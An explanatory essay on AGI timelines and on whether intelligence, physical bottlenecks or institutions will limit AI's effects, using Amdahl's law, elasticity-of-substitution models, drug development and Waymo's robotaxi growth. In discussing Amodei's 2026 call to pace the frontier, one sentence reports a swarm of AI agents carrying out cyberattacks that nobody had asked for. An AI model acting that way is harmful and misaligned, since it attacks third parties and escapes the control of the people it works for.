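# AGI timelines and whether intelligence or institutions will limit AI's effects

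## Two questions: when AGI arrives, and what limits change afterwards

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. There is no agreed test for whether a system has reached it, and forecasts of its arrival range from a year or two away to decades away. People also disagree about what happens once it exists. Some expect AGI to transform science and the economy within a few years, because they think a shortage of intelligence now holds back most progress. Others expect laws, organisations, physical experiments and human habits to limit the pace of change, however capable AI becomes.

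Drug development offers some evidence for both camps. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two versions of Claude, the company's AI model, had to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein, as many modern medicines do. In sessions of 24 or 48 hours, with almost no human help, the two models between them produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets. A specialist has historically needed weeks or months for each one. But laboratory tests of such designs still take weeks, and a binder is only a first step towards a drug, which must later be tested in people. The last and largest stage of trials before approval takes one to four years, according to *Step 3*, part of the US Food and Drug Administration's guide to clinical research. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*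 puts the time from first human trial to approval at about 10.5 years for a successful drug, based on data from 2011 to 2020.

### Early or late, fast or slow

Knowing when AGI will arrive is not enough to predict how fast the world will change afterwards, and people who agree on the date can still disagree widely about the pace.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AGI to arrive early and bring fast change. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that what he calls powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also take considerably longer. He has also said that AI could raise economic growth to roughly 10 to 15 percent a year.

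In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) share much of his view of AI but reject his view of the economy. They describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

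In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) doubts both that AGI will arrive soon and that it will bring sudden change. The Singularity is the idea that accelerating technology will fundamentally and almost instantaneously change what it means to be human. Quiggin puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power", an old joke about a date that never gets closer, so his forecast is loose at best. He responds to the growth forecasts of 2026 by reprinting his 2005 review of a book by the technologist Ray Kurzweil, which he says previewed nearly all of the current claims.

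That leaves a late arrival followed by fast change, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones comes closest to it. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, thinks it far from certain that machines will be able to do every human task within the next few decades. Until they can, the tasks that people still do will slow the whole economy down. But if AI eventually takes over nearly all of those tasks, he thinks growth could pass 5 percent a year, when US output per head has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic since June 30, 2026. The company approached him after he had finished the article.)

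Both sides of the argument cite a growth rate of about 5 percent. Moll and Imas offer it as the sober alternative to forecasts of 10 percent or more, though they add that it would already be massive. Jones compares it with 2 percent and presents it as a marked acceleration. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle compares such rates with past growth. In the late 1990s, the spread of broadband raised US growth by roughly one percentage point, to about 5 percent a year. The speed of change is an open question even within one AI company, since Anthropic has published AI scenarios with growth ranging from 2.4 percent a year through 5.4 to 15.4. Coyle likens the top figure to the pace that took China from poverty to a high-technology economy in 25 years.

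The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast how quickly AI will affect the economy and society without giving a date for AGI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect the large effects to take decades, because inventing a method, building products on it and getting people to adopt them each take time.

### Dates for different things

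Two people who give different years for AGI may simply have different machines in mind.

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and it can carry out tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", though his definition includes the caveat that the response time of the physical world may limit the copies.

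The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a broader definition of AGI, in which computing power can feasibly perform all economically valuable work. Read literally, that includes laying pipes and nursing the sick, so it requires capable robots, which Amodei's geniuses could do without. Charles Jones adds a condition about cost, focusing on the case where machines do every task at no higher cost than a person. A system that could do a lawyer's job for ten times the lawyer's fee would count towards AGI for Restrepo but wouldn't meet Jones's condition.

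The term transformative AI describes an effect on the world. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, takes it in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) from the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Benjamin Jones quantifies this as a tenfold increase in the rate of progress. He also notes that powerful AI is an input and transformative AI an outcome. Predicting a year for transformative AI therefore requires a view on how quickly the world responds to capable machines, which predicting a year for powerful AI does not. Someone could consistently expect powerful AI in 2028, Restrepo's AGI in 2045 and transformative AI never.

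Some researchers track time horizons, which they can measure on existing models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

The date of AGI and the speed of change are linked in one scenario, recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Amodei thinks this loop has already started, since AI writes much of the code at Anthropic and so speeds up work on the next generation of models. He wrote that one generation might be building the next autonomously within one to two years. If so, AI might go quickly from matching people to far surpassing them,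 and an early date would itself be a reason to expect fast change, at least in the laboratories that run the loop.

Narayanan (2026) concedes part of this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defends the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. But he also argues that no milestone a company might reach in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. On that view, even if recursive self-improvement succeeded, other factors would determine the speed of change outside the lab.

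### Where the bottleneck goes

A bottleneck is the step that limits a whole process, so improving the other steps adds little. People who expect fast change often say that intelligence is the bottleneck, which can mean two things that are easily confused. The first is that a shortage of intelligence limits progress now, because the world has too few good researchers and engineers, and more such work would speed things up. The second is that AI capability will still be the limit once AI is very advanced, so every further gain in capability will bring a comparable real-world gain.

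Someone can believe the claim about the present and reject the claim about the future, and the first claim even gives some reason to doubt the second. If thinking is the scarce input today and AI makes it abundant, something else, such as laboratory capacity or a regulator's approval, becomes the limit. A still smarter model would then add little until someone eased that limit.

Something similar has already happened with calculation. Benjamin Jones remarks that inverting the matrix for a single large statistical regression by hand would take him his entire lifetime, and that his computer does it in a minute. Economists run regressions constantly, but their understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate, because faster arithmetic doesn't supply the good questions and good data that regressions also need.

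The comparison may not fully carry over, because a sufficiently intelligent system could perhaps redesign an experiment to avoid a slow step, which arithmetic cannot do. Amodei has proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more gets done when intelligence is added and everything else stays the same, and he lists factors that limit those returns.

The answer probably varies greatly by activity. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Alex Tabarrok (2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the Singularity has already started and is "just wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson expects that nobody will ever again need him to prove a theorem, though he still unloads the dishwasher.

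### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a team's work, so with an uplift of 2x the work takes half the time. The number depends heavily on when the timing starts and stops. In a second test, Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from a contract laboratory's measurements of a chemical compound, and Claude returned a finished analysis within 25 minutes. A chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour, so the uplift is between 1.2x and 2.4x. But the laboratory's own report on the sample arrived four days after the first measurement, a normal delay for a place that handles one molecule at a time and has other work to do. Measured against those four days, the uplift is about 230x. Neither figure includes the time it took to make the compound.

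For a whole project, what counts is how much of the work AI speeds up as well as how much faster it makes that part. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. If the project used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − *f*, and the part that AI speeds up now takes *f*/*s*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

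speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

In a 100-day project with 90 days of analysis and writing and 10 days of waiting for cells to grow, *f* is 0.9. If AI makes the analysis and writing ten times faster, they take 9 days and the whole project takes 19, a speed-up of about 5.3x. Even if AI does them instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10x however much the AI improves. The bottleneck moves from analysis and writing to cell growth, which takes up a tenth of the original schedule but more than half of the 19-day one.

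| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |
| 90% | 1.8x | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 2x | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

The formula is Amdahl's law, which *AI's most important number has never been measured* traces to a four-page 1967 paper about parallel processors. Its main lesson for AI is that, past a certain point, being able to take on the awkward remaining tasks matters more than getting better at the ones AI already does. The right-hand half of the table shows that making 99 percent of the work ten times faster does nearly as much good as making 90 percent of it instantaneous. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the whole economy and call the slow remaining tasks weak links.

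Drug development is at the unfavourable end. If binder design takes three months and trials and review take 10.5 years, then, ignoring everything in between, a machine that did the design instantly would bring the drug to patients about 2 percent sooner.

That calculation assumes that the other steps stay the same, and much of the dispute over AI's effects is about whether they will. AI might take over some of them, which raises *f*. It might also make a slow step more productive without shortening it. According to the FDA, only about a third of drugs that enter phase 2 trials go on to phase 3. If AI picked better candidates, the same trials would yield more medicines, though each trial would last as long as before. Governments might also change the rules once the waiting became the obvious obstacle. But the other steps could get slower if many new candidates had to wait for the same laboratories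 and patients.

The record in medicine so far favours the cautious reading. AI has become good at identifying drug candidates, but Dan Primack and Claire Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that the resulting drugs still run into the same second-phase bottleneck as conventional ones. Anthropic does not really dispute this. It wants to speed up drug development from end to end, but acknowledges that many parts of that effort depend more on policy and operations than on better science.

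## Amodei's essay on the returns to intelligence, and models that put numbers on it

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei set aside when powerful AI will arrive and asked what would happen in the 5 to 10 years afterwards. He rejected two extreme answers. The first is the Singularity, in which the world is transformed within seconds or days. He objected that building hardware and running experiments take time. The second is that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because missing data or social obstacles already limit progress so much. He took this view seriously because the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias had raised it, though he doubted that either fully believed it. He replied that he could think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress.

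Amodei used the marginal returns to intelligence to find a position in between. Economists speak of the returns to labour, land and capital, which they call factors of production. More of one factor helps little when another is scarce, as when an air force that has run out of planes hires more pilots. He asked what becomes scarce once there is a great deal of intelligence.

### Five limits, and ways around them

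His list starts with the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. A project such as a cancer cure may therefore take a minimum amount of time, however much intelligence is applied to it. The second factor is the need for data. Particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but lack the accelerator measurements to choose between them. The third is that some systems are intrinsically complex. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict its behavior only slightly further ahead.

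The fourth factor is constraints from humans, which include laws, clinical trial rules, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, although the technologies worked. The last factor is physical laws, which limit how many transistors can fit reliably on a chip and set a minimum for the energy a computation uses.

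Most of these limits restrict progress more over a year than over a decade. Biologists might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now need live animals to learn. Physicists could build a bigger accelerator, and a government could set up a jurisdiction where trials involve less bureaucracy. So Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but less over time as intelligence is used to work around them, though some limits will never disappear completely and physical laws cannot be changed.

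His main forecast applies this to biology, where he thinks powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. That could include the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan. The argument begins with an estimate that about one major discovery a year arguably drives more than half of all progress in the field. These are mostly tools and techniques, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He then argues that a lot more talent would multiply the rate of such discoveries by ten or more:

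- A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than a long random search.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- Successful projects were often small efforts that few people had thought promising, so money was probably not what they lacked.
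- Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many AI copies could work on them at the same time.

Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess. The CRISPR story also has a less encouraging reading. An idea that looks obvious now may have been one of a great many plausible ones in 1990, and sorting through them would have taken laboratories as well as cleverness. The forecast also requires AI to do far more than analyse data. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and carries them out by controlling laboratory robots or telling human staff what to run.

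Amodei estimates only a tenfold speedup because getting 100 years of progress in a single year would require many things to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments, and he is very sceptical that this could happen. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which averages 100 years of progress a year or more. The two views are compatible if the limit is a fixed delay. There would be few results while the first rounds of experiments ran, and then a huge number of parallel projects could finish together.

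Amodei wrote in a footnote that recursive self-improvement would probably happen but that "its effect will be smaller than you might imagine", because the marginal returns to intelligence diminish. He expected AI to keep getting smarter quickly, while factors other than intelligence increasingly determined the speed of science outside AI.

### From a footnote to a reason for slowing down

By the time he published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, Amodei was presenting the limits mainly as a source of delay. He accepted that some companies would take years to adopt AI, but wrote that this would "merely buy us time", since start-ups would help the slow companies or replace them. He didn't expect physical work to protect employees for long either, because AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them. He still thought many social consequences might come a few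 years after powerful AI. He also called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because if one company or country held back, others would carry on.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found that essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Amodei (2026) changed his position in September with his next essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, driven primarily by its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation with speed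 limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though Amodei still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

In 2024 Amodei played down AI improving AI in a footnote, but two years later it became his first reason for slowing down. The footnote was mostly about effects outside AI, though, and his forecast for those has hardly changed. In 2024 he imagined the great medical advances arriving in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI came soon, which means 2031 to 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which gives the same dates. These are round numbers, so the match is limited evidence. Still, someone who thought medicine lacked only intelligence would have brought the date forward after that summer's events.

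### How easily one input replaces another

The effect of extra intelligence depends on how well it can substitute for whatever is scarce. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which producers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At very high values, they are nearly interchangeable, like two brands of petrol. Below a threshold of 1, the scarce input caps total output no matter how plentiful the other becomes.

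A hypothetical economy has two equally weighted inputs, intelligence *I* and physical capacity *P* (machines, laboratories and manual labor). Both inputs and output start at 1. Intelligence then rises a hundredfold while physical capacity stays at 1.

With an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the two inputs, an average that the smaller number dominates:

output = 1 / (0.5/*P* + 0.5/*I*) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 1.98

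With an elasticity of 1, output is the geometric mean:

output = √(*P* × *I*) = √100 = 10

Both are cases of one formula, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES function. With equal weights it is output = (0.5*P*^ρ + 0.5*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ) and the geometric mean is the limit as ρ approaches zero. Other values of the elasticity give these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the intelligence | With 10,000 times | With no limit on intelligence |
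|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

This table captures much of the disagreement about AI's effects. Two people can agree that AI will become 10,000 times more capable or more plentiful, yet one will expect output to double while the other expects it to grow a hundredfold. Evidence about AI's capabilities cannot settle their argument, because they already agree on those. For someone who assumes an elasticity of 0.5, gains beyond the first hundredfold add almost nothing to output.

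### A physical sector that AI cannot replace

The Brookings Institution working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) uses the CES function to model a whole economy. Konrad Kording comes from AI research and Ioana Marinescu is an economist, and they hoped to turn their fields' disagreement about outcomes into one about parameters.

The model divides the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything that people can do virtually, and the physical sector covers everything that requires someone or something to be there. The division doesn't depend on skill, so surgery, classroom teaching and live advocacy in court are all physical. Each sector combines workers with capital, which is effective computing power in the intelligence sector and machinery and buildings in the physical sector. AI replaces workers easily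 in intelligence tasks, but machines replace them much less easily in physical ones. Workers move between the sectors until an additional worker would contribute the same amount in either one.

The economy then combines the output of the two sectors with an elasticity of 0.6. With equal weights, as in the table, unlimited intelligence would multiply total output by only 2.8. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation and illustrate it with schools. AI could improve the teaching materials, but a teacher still has to deliver them in a classroom, and beyond some point better materials no longer help. They add a weaker kind of saturation inside the intelligence sector, where doubling all the inputs yields slightly less than double the output.

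The model's main purpose is to predict wages. As AI takes over virtual work, people move into the physical sector, which pushes wages there down. But cheap intelligence also makes physical work more productive, which pushes wages up. In the baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall as automation proceeds. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages keep rising and level off some time after AI has replaced every worker in the intelligence sector. Wages can rise without limit only if the two sectors are substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 1.

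As evidence for saturation, Kording and Marinescu point to information technology. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, yet its contribution to annual economic growth peaked at no more than one percentage point, in the 1990s and 2000s. They also cite research showing that each scientist contributes less to progress than before, even though there are more researchers and their computers have improved. The growth record fits their model well. The decline in research productivity is weaker evidence, because it would also occur if the remaining scientific problems were harder, in which case more intelligence might be what science needs.

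### How much faster research could go

Benjamin Jones, whose paper opens with Amodei's remarks on the marginal returns to intelligence, models research instead of the whole economy. In his model, a project consists of many tasks, and its speed depends on the share of tasks that AI and other machines can do, how productive the machines are at them, and how much a poorly performed task holds back the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks determines this last factor, the strength of the bottlenecks. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money to make the fastest progress, and gives a task to a machine only when the machine yields more per dollar than a person would.

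In Jones's main example, the elasticity is 0.5 and machines account for a third of research spending, since American and international statistics put labour's share at about two-thirds. If machines became infinitely good at what they already do while people kept all their present tasks, a third of the work would disappear and research would go 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. The laboratory could also shift the third of its budget that it had saved to the remaining tasks, which would speed up research by another factor of 1.5. Together, these gains would make research 2.25 times as fast.

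Even that is generous, because much of the non-labour third pays for buildings, materials and instruments such as microscopes. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, the maximum falls to 1.44. The budget step also assumes the laboratory can hire more people at today's wages. Jones considers this a reasonable starting point because research is only about 3 percent of the economy, but wages would surely rise if every laboratory tried to hire more people at once.

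Much larger gains become possible when AI takes over tasks that people do now. If it takes over a quarter of them, three-quarters of two-thirds, or one half, of the original burden remains, and the maximum speed-up is 2 × 2 = 4. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table, all of which assume that machines are infinitely productive at every task they do.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up of research |
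|---|---|
| None | 2.25x |
| 25% | 4x |
| 50% | 9x |
| 75% | 36x |
| 90% | 225x |

A tenfold acceleration therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however capable it is. If AI takes over 60 percent of the tasks, machines must become about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it takes over 80 percent, they need to become only about 10 times as productive. However, if machines do half of all research tasks today and take over the rest without becoming more productive, progress speeds up by a factor of only 2.25.

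Amodei also predicts a tenfold speedup in biology. In the model, that is within reach even with strong bottlenecks, provided AI can take over most of what biologists now do. Amodei defines his virtual biologist as performing all of a biologist's tasks, which would meet this condition, but it performs some of them by telling people which experiments to run. Jones counts any task a person carries out as a human task, even if AI thought of it. Amodei sees AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle, while Jones cites it as a spectacular gain on a narrow set of tasks that did little by itself to speed up drug design.

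Jones thinks superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. The areas that advance slowly then create a second bottleneck by holding back growth in the whole economy. He still thinks AI could be important. If it raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

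### A number that nobody has measured

Neither elasticity comes from observations of AI. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that no one has directly measured how well intelligence substitutes for physical work. They took 0.6 from estimates of how easily American manufacturers replace labour with capital, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligent one. Jones relies on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the elasticity in hundreds of scientific and technological fields from differences in the people who worked together. For the median field, it was about 0.5.

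The two figures are close, but one describes sectors of an economy and the other contributions to a piece of research, so neither is much evidence for the other. Both also come from ordinary differences between factories or between teams, and nobody knows whether they would hold if one input grew a hundredfold. A modest error would matter a great deal. In the first table, moving from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles the effect of 100 times more intelligence and raises the ceiling from 2.8 to 16.

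As a rough check, Jones suggests looking for cases where one important research task has already become vastly easier and seeing whether progress exploded. The economists' one-minute regressions are one such case. Another is telescopes and microscopes, which improved on the human eye almost without limit but brought no comparable jump in the overall rate of discovery. This suggests a low elasticity, at least when only a few tasks improve. Jones thinks researchers could also measure the elasticity directly by breaking a piece of research into small parts and varying the effort that goes into each. PaperBench shows that such a breakdown is feasible, since it divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately gradable tasks.

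The elasticity probably also depends on how long people have to adjust. Amodei claims that intelligence finds ways around other factors, which in effect means that the elasticity is low in the first year and higher after ten years. For example, a good simulation that replaces an animal experiment turns a physical task into a virtual one. Kording and Marinescu recognise this possibility and say that optimists about the very long run need either high substitutability or technology that keeps turning physical tasks into virtual ones.

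### Robots, mice and regulators

Some critics find Amodei's forecast far too conservative. They ask why AI would stay at the level of a country of geniuses for 5 to 10 years when the geniuses could be designing better AI, better chips and new power plants. Amodei's answer, in his footnote, is that smarter systems would run into the same obstacles. The critics reply that AI could devote more thought to each obstacle than civilisation has ever given to any subject, and that nobody can be confident it would find no way past. Amodei also wrote that his predicted pace is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence, so his forecast may reflect what he thinks people could tolerate as well as what he thinks is possible.

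Every ceiling in the first table assumes that physical capacity stays fixed. The critics' best argument is that AI might expand it by designing robots that build laboratories, factories and more robots. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a hundredfold increase in intelligence, doubling physical capacity raises output from 1.98 to 3.9, and increasing it tenfold raises output to 18. Once intelligence is abundant, output grows almost in proportion to physical capacity, so saturation would be temporary if AI could make that capacity grow quickly.

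Kording and Marinescu doubt that it will grow quickly, because robots have improved much more slowly than AI. The average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. That price halved roughly every 13 years, whereas the price of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months. But these figures reflect how fast robotics advances with human engineers, which is what the critics expect to change.

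More robots would still not make each experiment shorter. A laboratory with 10,000 mice can test more ideas at once than a laboratory with ten, but its mice don't age any faster. Neither economic model captures this, because both treat physical capacity as an amount and leave out sequences of steps that each take a fixed time. AI-built laboratories could remove the limit in a field that lacks capacity, but they would help much less in one that has to wait for each result before planning the next experiment. Amodei suggests, though, that AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing experiments better and learning more from each.

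Other critics think Amodei underrates the limits, especially the human ones, and he has moved some way towards their view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that outside AI itself he worried more about regulators slowing progress than about their missing important risks. A drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he warned that without reforms AI would "simply jam or overload this system". He wants agencies to decide now what standard an AI simulation must meet before it can replace a slow test. Until they do, even a perfect prediction of a drug's toxicity saves no time, because the company still has to run the animal study.

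## The case that institutions set the pace: AI as normal technology

Amodei treats slow regulators as an obstacle that a determined government could remove. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such obstacles, of which regulation is only one of many, will largely determine how fast AI changes the world. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call both transformative and "normal". A normal technology in their sense can cause upheaval, but it does so gradually, and people and institutions can still influence its course. They present the essay as a worldview and describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities.

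### Four stages and what slows each one

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or company decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider change in working practices, organisations, laws and norms that allows people to benefit from the product. In slides for a World Bank conference, based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gave an example of each stage, a measure of it and some factors that slow it. He called the last two stages early adoption and adaptation.

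| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

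Narayanan and Kapoor blame much of the excitement about AI on people who measure the first stage and draw conclusions about the last. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Lab vs. Life*, they object that the exam mostly tests memorised knowledge, which language models are good at, and neglects practical skills that are far harder to test in a standard format. They think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. Surveys can also mislead. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

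"AI as Normal Technology" expects AI to spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and says that its use in such areas lags decades behind innovation. One reason is that nobody can test a complex model in advance under every condition it will meet. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

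Sometimes a job survives even though the technology works. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. In his slides, Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades, and he knows of no capability at which radiologists outperform AI that would explain this growth. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Radiologists may also be better at things nobody has thought to test, in which case AI's capability is still the constraint.

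The later stages also limit the earlier ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player after three hours of training. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But this took more than two decades because the cars had to drive on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think most work is more like driving than chess. Once AI has learned what it can from the internet, it has to learn by doing, so slow adoption slows invention. When that means testing drugs or economic policies on people, they think societies probably will not, and should not, let the experiments multiply quickly.

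### What electricity did to factories

Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as an example of slow adaptation. Light bulbs existed by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to the History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and some machines had to be close to it even if that didn't suit the order of the work. At first, factories that switched to electricity just replaced the steam engine with an electric dynamo, and productivity barely improved. Owners realised only later that they could redesign the whole factory on a single floor.

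In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economist Brad DeLong cites Paul David's study of American manufacturing. Inventors had built the dynamo by the 1870s, but factories took nearly half a century to take full advantage of it because they first needed new layouts, skills and business models.

That half-century includes at least two delays. Owners had to work out how to design an electric factory, and then they had to pay for one, often while the old building still worked. Something very good at factory design might have shortened the first delay by decades but the second hardly at all. We can't tell from the total how long each delay lasted, so it is weaker evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view than it first appears.

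### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a good test of the argument because mistakes can kill, governments control access to the roads, and ride counts are public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the American leader. Its weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026, according to Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* dates the 250,000 mark to April 2025, and McKanna's *Waymo Robotaxi Surges to 450,000 Weekly Paid Rides* (2025) reports 450,000 for that December. Most of the later numbers come from FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*, a forecast that collects the company's disclosures.

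| Date | Paid rides per week | Vehicles | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | more than 3,000 | – |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | – | 10 |
| April to June 2026 | – | 3,871 | 11 |
| November 2026 | over 500,000 | 4,488 | 13 or 15, depending on the count |

Waymo's weekly ridership grew fivefold in the eleven months to April 2025 and doubled in the eleven months to March 2026. Alphabet gave no weekly number with its July or October results, and the published figure was still "over half a million" when a spokesperson repeated it in mid-November. Ridership has probably grown since March, because weekly driverless mileage rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week and considers it highly improbable that Waymo will reach its target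 of a million by the end of the year.

Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, or about 60 billion a week, so Waymo's 6 million miles a week are roughly one mile in 10,000. If its mileage doubled every year, Waymo would still need about ten years to reach a tenth of American driving. The company could therefore grow very fast while its technology spreads slowly through the country.

When Waymo (2026) announced a $16 billion funding round in February, an investor said its cars had "significantly fewer serious injury crashes compared to human drivers". Investors are not neutral, but the cars had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025, enough for a meaningful comparison of injuries. Deaths are harder to compare because human drivers would be expected to cause only about two over that distance, given the American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles. A fair comparison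 also has to match the roads and the weather.

Vehicle supply alone would probably have kept Waymo from reaching a million rides a week. Its fleet grew from 3,000 vehicles in December to 3,871 in June, so each vehicle provided roughly 130 to 165 rides a week in March. At that rate, a million weekly rides would require 6,000 to 7,700 vehicles, and Waymo had 4,488 in November. Waymo (2026) reported in October that it was still ramping up production of a new version of its Ojai vehicle at a plant in Arizona and expected new Hyundai vehicles to join the fleet in December.

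Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides there within months, but Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports much slower progress where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Local opposition may be part of the reason, since politicians who dislike robotaxis can often keep them out by not passing any rules.

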